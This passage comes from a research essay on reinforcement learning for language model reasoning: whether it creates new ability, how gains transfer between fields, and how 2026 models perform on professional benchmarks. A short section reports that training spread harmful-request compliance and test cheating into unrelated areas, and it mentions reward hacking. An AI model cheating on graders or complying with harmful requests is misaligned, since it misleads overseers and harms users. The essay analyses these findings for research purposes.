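Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

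With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to school arithmetic problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model did so on 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

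They conclude that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. In support, they show that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They leave open whether much longer training would let a model produce solutions its base model could not.

### Evidence that training can go further

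The best-known contrary result is ProRL (2025), which trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for unusually long, about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but stopped growing on others.

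*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Training software often makes 8 attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and at that rate it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't add to the set of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers more alike, so that it no longer solves some other problems.

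Researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. After the fifth pass through the training problems, more training hardly helped. On two difficult benchmarks, the average score on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% by the twentieth pass, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

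Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed. A model learns nothing from such problems under ordinary group-relative training, so they penalized every failed attempt, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

This suggests that the narrowing comes partly from how developers use their training compute and is partly avoidable. However, the experiments used one model and one set of training problems. And a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

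Cheng and colleagues' October 2026 experiments also had mixed results. In mathematics, the most common result was a higher score on one attempt and a lower score on 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and on 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

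They also sorted solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

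Those strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent. If a base model uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, there is a 44% chance that it won't use it in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies could produce both the gains and the losses.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training does expand what a model can do, because it can perfect small skills and combine them into solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 97%, the model will solve the problem 54% of the time. It can then do something it practically couldn't do before, without having learned any new kind of step.

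That makes the distinction between new ability and more reliable ability less clear. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which training sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence. The 2026 experiments fit this reasonably well, though they used much smaller models than the leading companies do, and probably far less training.

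### Improvement from random grades

One experiment seems to show that training can raise a model's score without teaching it anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned grades. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from training with correct grades.

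The effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random grades. Even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the rule that limits how far one batch can change the model. With random grades, clipping can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. The Qwen model tends to reason in a style like computer code, which improves its performance.

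Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-grade experiment with similar results and attributes unreliable findings like these to contaminated data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this because its own training problems don't appear among the sources that Qwen's developers list. That is only moderate evidence, since such lists may be incomplete and the test could have leaked even if the training problems hadn't.

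A third explanation is that stronger models benefit more because more of their randomly rewarded attempts happen to be correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. Two versions of OLMo 2, from just before and just after a small amount of extra text training, received the same attempts and the same random grades. The results still differed, so what a model has already learned from text must matter too.

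Random grades contain no information about which answers are right, so at least part of Qwen's improvement must have come from ability it already had. Training with correct grades could still add new ability, but a large gain by one model on an old benchmark is weak evidence of it. Researchers should test other model families and newer problems.

### What this means for general intelligence

Reinforcement learning is still very valuable even if it only selects among things a model can already do. A patient with a medical question needs one good answer, because if a model gave her 256 answers that included a good one, she couldn't tell which it was.

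But selection can only reinforce successes that the base model produces in a realistic number of attempts. The number matters because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. If a base model would write a workable plan for reorganising a hospital once in a billion attempts, 256 attempts give it about a 1 in 4 million chance, so there would almost never be a success to reward. On this view, more graded training would bring a model up to the limit set by its base model, and developers would need better base models, or examples from experts or stronger models, to raise that limit. General intelligence would then depend on text prediction at least as much as on automatic grading.

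If training can also combine skills into new ones, developers could keep moving a model on to harder problems, as Patel's invented believer expects. That would strengthen the case for training on automatically graded tasks, though only in fields with enough problems of intermediate difficulty. Each new level would take more compute if the model passed less often and its attempts grew longer.

OpenAI's solutions to old mathematical problems fit both views, since its base model may have had a tiny chance of finding each one. They show that in mathematics, even if the base model sets a limit, that limit can be beyond what people had already achieved. Mathematics has an unusually full written record and exact checks, so the limit may be much lower in work that people rarely write down.

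## Do gains in mathematics and code transfer to other tasks?

Some optimists expect a model that practises mathematics and code to get better at law, medicine and management too. Researchers can't tell from commercial models whether this happens, because companies disclose too little about their training. Academic researchers have run smaller experiments instead, in which they train open models on one subject and test them on others. Gains outside the training subject are common but uneven, and the same training often makes a model worse at something else.

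The oldest evidence, which Toner cites, is a 2022 finding that models trained on code reason better even in ordinary language, plausibly because programs spell out steps that prose skips. But those models learned by predicting code, not by having their attempts graded. The finding is a good reason to include code in a base model's training text, but it doesn't show that later practice on graded programming problems will improve a model's legal advice.

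### Open models compared with their starting points

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models, all trained with reinforcement learning on disclosed data, with the models they were built from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task in a model's training and fell by 3.2 points on the others.

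Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects and six got better. Eight also got worse on their training subjects, so they had no gain to transfer. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner family of programming models, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 30 points on programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points on both.

Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the reasoning. Proofs and programs follow fixed rules, whereas a legal question may depend on a loosely worded document and conflicting evidence.

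Because these models differ in much more than their training subjects, the team also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each: one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else combined, although it improved at programming. The copy trained on other subjects got better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge-intensive tests, even though those tests were meant to match its training. One possible explanation is that training slightly improved its reasoning, but the model was too small to know the medical and legal facts it needed.

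The choice of starting model may have hidden some transfer. DeepSeek had already trained the model on R1's written reasoning, so before the experiment began it had probably picked up habits such as rechecking its work. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

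### Learning from one's own attempts

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a more hopeful result. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other tasks. The exceptions had mostly been trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating worked solutions.

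To compare the two methods directly, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter base model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including the long reasoning.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
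| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both methods taught mathematics well. Reinforcement also raised every other score in the table, while imitation lowered four of them.

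The team sums up such results in a transferability index. For a group *g* of *n* tests, it first takes the average relative gain,

$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{\text{score after}_b-\text{score before}_b}{\text{score before}_b}$$

and then divides this by the relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 100 means that the other tests improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index means that they got worse. On other reasoning tests, the index was 79.6 for the reinforcement copy and 68.6 for the imitation copy. On tests that need little reasoning, it was 29.3 for the reinforcement copy and −41.2 for the imitation copy.

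The index exaggerates gains that start from a very low score. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the reinforcement copy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, its index of 29.3 would be about 5. The index of 79.6 depends just as heavily on a planning test where the base model scored 10.7%. Dividing by the mathematics gain also distorts the index. A third copy, which imitated short solutions, got an index of 741.5 because it improved only a little at mathematics.

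A capable model that scores 10% on simple questions is probably failing to answer in the expected form, so some of these gains may come from a raw text predictor learning to do that. The gains in science and programming are better evidence of transfer because the model already did reasonably well on those tests.

Reinforcement trains a model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce someone else's text, including phrasing that has nothing to do with being right. Huan and colleagues asked both copies of the model to write a resignation email to a boss, then counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement copy's output had 14 such tokens and the imitation copy's had 158, including many uses of "Wait", a habit that helps with a hard equation but not with an email like this.

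Researchers call learning from a model's own attempts on-policy training. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies it as the main cause of transfer, whether the training uses rewards or supervised learning. *ROSS* (2026) supports this with a larger model, which has 35 billion parameters. Retraining the model on its own attempts at mathematics problems raised every score the researchers measured outside mathematics. Simply training it to imitate its own successful attempts did even better on three of those tests.

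Huan and colleagues may also have stopped the imitation training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 20,480 worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they too saw little transfer, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Many scores dipped before they recovered. For the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

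Ren and colleagues also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. The game contains no science, so the model most likely learned problem-solving habits, such as abandoning dead ends and checking results. This is good evidence for the mechanism Lambert and Toner proposed. But the model got slightly worse at following instructions, and when the researchers gave weaker models long worked solutions to mathematics problems, those models copied the length of the reasoning without much benefit.

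### How close two tasks are

A task's subject is a poor guide to which training will improve performance on it. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 automatically graded problems in six areas. To test transfer, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one area at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science generally rose even when the training problems came from another area. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" tasks improved little without training on problems from the same area.

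In a simulation task, the model has to work out a program's output, or its input, without running it. Practice at writing programs barely improved performance on this task, although both involve code. The researchers suggest that base models have read so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reasoning practice helps them use what they know. Base models have seen far fewer logic grids, so they need direct practice at solving them.

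Transfer also depends on difficulty. Training in other areas improved scores on easy programming tests much more than on hard ones. Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. When the smaller model was trained mostly on hard mathematics instead of the full range of difficulty, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, an easy programming test.

Training on all six areas worked about as well as training on each one separately, and sometimes better. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 on Zebra puzzles, which involve matching people to houses from a list of clues. Three rival models trained on mathematics or a range of mostly scientific subjects scored 1.0 or less, though scores that low are probably partly due to trouble with the answer format.

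The researchers also ran two tests unlike anything in the training set. The Guru model scored 35.8 and 18.6 on them, slightly below the best rival's 39.6 and 19.8. A larger version, with 32 billion parameters, matched its best rival on one and scored 5.5 points higher on the other. Most of the improvement was therefore in the areas the models had trained on, which supports the grading route more than the transfer route.

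Training on one task can greatly improve performance on a very similar one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on six social tasks, two of which involved haggling over a price. Training on one haggling task raised the model's score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491. Training directly on that second task raised its score to 0.838 but had an average effect of about zero on the other five tasks.

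Gains also transfer to some less closely related tasks, but not to others. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a model trained to use textbooks while working on mathematical proofs. The model gained 4.5 points on reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 points on applying systems of rules, but got worse at carrying out procedures.

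Developers may be able to exploit these differences. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the next training subject partly by how much it is likely to help the others. The method estimates this by comparing how training on each subject changes the model, so it needs no extra attempts or tests. If it works at scale, developers could get more transfer from the same computing power, though only to subjects connected in some way to the graded ones.

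### Whether mathematics is a special starting point

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether a model needs to train on mathematics problems to get better at mathematics and code. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the source of the prompts and the kind of grader separately. One copy trained on mathematics problems graded by an exact answer check, and another on ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model without reference answers.

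| Test | Before training | Mathematics with exact check | Chat with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics and code and did far better on everyday requests, so transfer was stronger from chat to mathematics than the reverse. When exact checks graded the training answers, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, stayed low even with questions from many subjects (35.1%). When the reward model graded them, the score rose from 34.3% with mathematics prompts to 54.0% with an equal mix of mathematics and chat, and to 61.2% with chat alone. A different model judge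 gave lower scores but still ranked chat training first.

About 1,000 chat prompts were enough to produce most of the gain in mathematics and programming, which weakens the idea that mathematics and code are uniquely good at teaching a model to reason. The training probably brought out ability the base model already had, and many kinds of practice may do that equally well. Hu and colleagues' models trained on knowledge-intensive subjects also improved at mathematics, by an average of 21.4 points.

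Mathematics still has the practical advantage that exact grades stay reliable over long training. Yin and colleagues' runs lasted only 60 rounds, with answers of up to about 3,000 tokens. DeepSeek kept its training on preference scores short to avoid reward hacking, but trained on checked answers for far longer. Long runs on hard problems may still need exact grading. The better AIME results from mathematics training in the table are weak evidence of this, because the advantage reversed in a model with 8 billion parameters.

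Training on mathematics can also transfer better than training on other checkable subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports improvements over the base model in nine of 12 pairs of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics improved results in every other subject, while training on database queries lowered results in mathematics by 4 points. These figures are statistical guarantees of minimum accuracy rather than ordinary scores, so they are more useful for comparing subjects than for judging the size of the gains.

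### How the same training can help and hurt

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, a different team from the Guru researchers, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not raise its scores on every other test.

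To explain this, the team treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and the change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the new problem resembles the training problems. In their simplified model, the probability of choosing strategy *z* on a new problem *x′* is

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

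The fraction shows how much more or less often the model now uses the strategy on training problem *x*ᵢ. The exponent *c*ᵢ measures the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two problems.

Suppose a model trains on a single problem, which it solves by either exact calculation or rough estimation. Training raises its use of exact calculation on that problem from 30% of attempts to 90%. On a new task, the model used each strategy half the time before training. After training, it calculates exactly on about 95% of attempts at the new task if the overlap is 1, 82% if the overlap is 0.5, and still 50% if there is no overlap.

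Training on mathematics and code raises a model's score on new tasks that need calculation. But it makes the model worse at questions for which nobody has exact figures, such as a manager asking whether a new market is worth entering. More of the training transfers when the tasks are similar, but it helps only if it suits what the new task requires.

The proof assumes fixed internal representations and training problems that don't overlap with one another. Real models don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. The proof shows how one training set could produce both gains and losses, but it can't predict which tasks will improve in a commercial model.

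### Unwanted traits also spread

Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions that included long reasoning. The models became better at reasoning but more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their written reasoning, they justified complying by, for example, claiming that the answer was for educational purposes. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning increased compliance much less, so the increase seems to come from the reasoning habits rather than the mathematics.

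Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. This supports the claim that graded training can have effects far beyond its subject. But the optimists' case depends on useful skills spreading, and cheating may spread more easily than skills do because it requires no new knowledge. The finding also makes faulty graders a more serious problem, since a weak test that rewards cheating in one subject may also harm the model's work in others.

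### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the variation in these results. Huan, Yin, the Guru team and their colleagues started with raw base models and found large gains outside the training subject. Hu and colleagues mostly used models that could already follow instructions, and found small gains or losses. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen was a raw base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions.

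DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. Its reasoning-only round started with a model that already wrote readable answers and raised its AlpacaEval score by less than 6 points, whereas Yin and colleagues' mathematics training raised a raw base model's score by more than 25. The comparison is rough because the judges and training recipes differed. But a first round of training on almost any subject may bring out a lot of existing ability, with less transfer from later rounds. If so, leading companies should expect less transfer from each further batch of mathematics, because their models had that first round long ago.

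Transfer also depends on the information a model already has, because checking helps only when there is something to check against. In the café owner's memo, a model can compare the notice date with the lease it was given. It can't detect that a court decision has lost its authority unless it learned about the later ruling in training or looks it up. This could explain why mathematics training often helps with science questions, whose subject matter is well covered in base models' training data, but did not help a tiny model with law and medicine.

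The training method affects a model's risk of losing old skills. A model that learns from its own attempts stays close to what it could already do. Imitation requires good solutions to copy, a capable model, and enough training for performance to recover from an initial dip. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained their imitation models for only one and a half passes through the data and found widespread losses, which may partly reflect that dip. Gemma lost more than Qwen, perhaps because another Qwen model had written the solutions.

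Studies disagree on whether gains transfer better in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the subjects they were trained on, but not correspondingly more in others. The Guru team saw similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, while Ren and colleagues found that stronger models transferred more. Size probably matters mainly because larger models already know more and reason better before this training, but researchers haven't separated these effects.

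### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments could underestimate transfer in frontier models. The largest model in these studies has 35 billion parameters, and the controlled training runs were short by commercial standards. Frontier models contain much more knowledge of law and medicine that better reasoning can use. Companies also train them on a much wider range of tasks, which may teach general skills that no single subject does.

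Experiments on small models could also overestimate transfer. Frontier models already answer in the right format and check their work, so they can't gain those habits from more training. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics and code came from the first thousand chat prompts, and Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training subject widened during training before levelling off. If transfer to other work also levels off early, training on a thousand times more mathematics would improve a model's mathematics and little else. Small-model experiments can't show whether this happens in frontier models.

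A company with a frontier base model could test this directly. It would first train five copies on the same small set of readable answers, so that learning the format wouldn't be mistaken for transfer. One copy would get no further training. Three would train only on mathematics and code, each with ten times the computing power of the one before. The fifth would train on graded tasks in law, medicine and management, to show what direct training in those fields achieves.

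Practising professionals in those three fields would then compare the copies' work on realistic tasks, without knowing which copy produced it. If they truly preferred one copy's work 55% of the time, detecting that preference would take about 780 independent comparisons per field by the usual statistical standard. The company should also test whether each copy cheats or complies with harmful requests.

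If the professionals' preference for the mathematics-trained copies kept growing with each tenfold increase, that would support the transfer route much more strongly than any current study does. If the preference stopped growing after the first increase, developers would need graders or expert examples for most other fields.

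## How current systems perform outside mathematics and code

Until a company publishes an experiment like that, outsiders have to judge from the scores of finished products, and the companies don't disclose what they trained those products on. If a new model gets better at, say, handling insurance claims, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **Transfer.** Skills from mathematics and code carried over. The model should then also improve at tasks nobody could have trained it on, such as newly invented games.
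- **Direct training.** The company built graded practice tasks for insurance claims. Gains should then be largest in fields where the company has built such tasks, and shrink when a test differs from the practice.
- **Tools.** The software around the model gained a search engine, a better memory or a second model that checks the work. The score should then fall when someone takes the tool away.

All three can apply to the same model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 flagship, mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't list the tasks. Astra's scores on professional work are therefore poor evidence of transfer, though they can still support the grading route.

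### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to rule out direct training by using games that are new to the model. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and confirmed that people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people who finished the same level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

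ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.2% in July, the highest score at the time. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores differ because they used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game.

The official harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move, using only its past moves and brief notes. The harness behind the 99.9% score keeps the reasoning and summarises long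 conversations. These two settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Memory affected Astra's score more than thinking time did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the memory-preserving harness, well above its best score in the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the memory-preserving harness with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

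The score with the better memory reflects what customers can use, since that memory relies on documented features that any developer can call. But ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. Neither score is evidence against the complaint that models stop learning after release, because playing a game doesn't change the model's weights.

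Of the results here, this one best supports the transfer route. Astra reduced unfamiliar games to short, code-like notes about objects and rules. In a separate setup where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added tools for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. It seems to have applied its programming skill to a new kind of problem.

Astra's result on these games doesn't prove transfer, though. Games are easy to grade and 25 of these are public, so OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar ones. Unlike a pay negotiation, the games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which suit a programmer. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is general intelligence.

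### Office work that takes hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and recovering an employee's details from an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Two people completed each task before release, so the tasks are possible.

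When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the older OSWorld test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

Scores on the new test are easy to misread because there are two kinds. Tasks have about 27 checks on average. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, while full completion requires passing all of them. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checks would average 95% on the partial score but complete only 25% of its tasks. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%.

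OpenAI's launch post reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. These are partial scores on an offline subset, which has 82 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new software. They don't mean that completion rose from 20.6% to 72.6%, and they aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's partial score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks, gives a better idea of how often newer models finish. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%. Astra's pass rate is 42.6%.

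The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* support those who doubt transfer, at least for the models of June 2026. The agents could click, type and program well enough, but they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. The models the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. As with the car wash question, the models' habit of checking their work evidently hadn't fully carried over from mathematics.

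But the result does not rule out training on automatically graded tasks as a route to general intelligence. Model judges determine only about 12% of the total score, and programs check the rest, so developers can build similar tasks and train on them. The rise in scores since June is consistent with either direct training or longer memory.

### Exam questions with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, vetted by experts, in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. A table compiled by R&D World (2026) in June shows how much tools contribute:

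| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

Comparing GPT-5.5's score with tools to Opus 4.8's score without them puts the two models in the wrong order. Refusals also affect scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test and refused 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the questions it answered right.

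In September, OpenAI listed scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, both with tools. Yet Astra was nearly 10 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Being better at mathematics evidently doesn't make a model better at everything. The comparison is only weak evidence against transfer, because the two companies' models also differ in how much they learned from text.

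Results on Humanity's Last Exam can't help decide whether scaled training on automatically graded tasks will produce general intelligence, because its questions have answer keys and both optimists and skeptics expect models to keep improving on questions like that.

### Work that clients pay for

GDPval is an OpenAI dataset of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a stage plan for a touring band. In the original 2025 study, OpenAI compared models' work with that of industry experts. According to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate, 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 38.8%. The older GPT-4o had 12.4%. These rates may include ties, but a model close to 50% is still producing work about as good as an expert's on these tasks.

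The newest scores don't show whether models have since overtaken the experts, because the ranking doesn't include any humans. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models by comparing their work, using the Elo system from chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, but its lead over the next two models was well within the margin of error. The scale sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with that version.

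Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, Sol, on the previous version of this test, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between them. This result fits poorly with the transfer route, because Astra was much better than Sol at mathematics but slightly worse on this broad set of professional tasks. Astra may have scored lower because it took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45.

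Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has a stricter human standard. It covers 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. For each project, three trained reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

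The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's figure as 16.1% when the result came out.

Some of this rise came from tools. The launch tests allowed $30 of computing per project. The new tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it had no further criticisms or the money ran out. But Opus 4.8 had the same kind of setup as Fable 5 and did about half as well, so the model itself probably made a large difference.

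The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring general intelligence under the working definition, because it compares a model's work on whole paid projects with a professional's. By that standard, the doubters are right about mid-2026, when the best model fell short on about 84% of projects. The speed at which scores have risen favours the optimists, but it doesn't show what kind of training caused the rise. Training on code may help a model build a 3D object, but a company can also train the model on 3D design directly.

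These projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or that nobody can judge until much later. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that improve on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark to become more useful in practice too. But they think the tasks in these tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do the whole job.

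The index also gives a warning about model judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which averaged 3.3%. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

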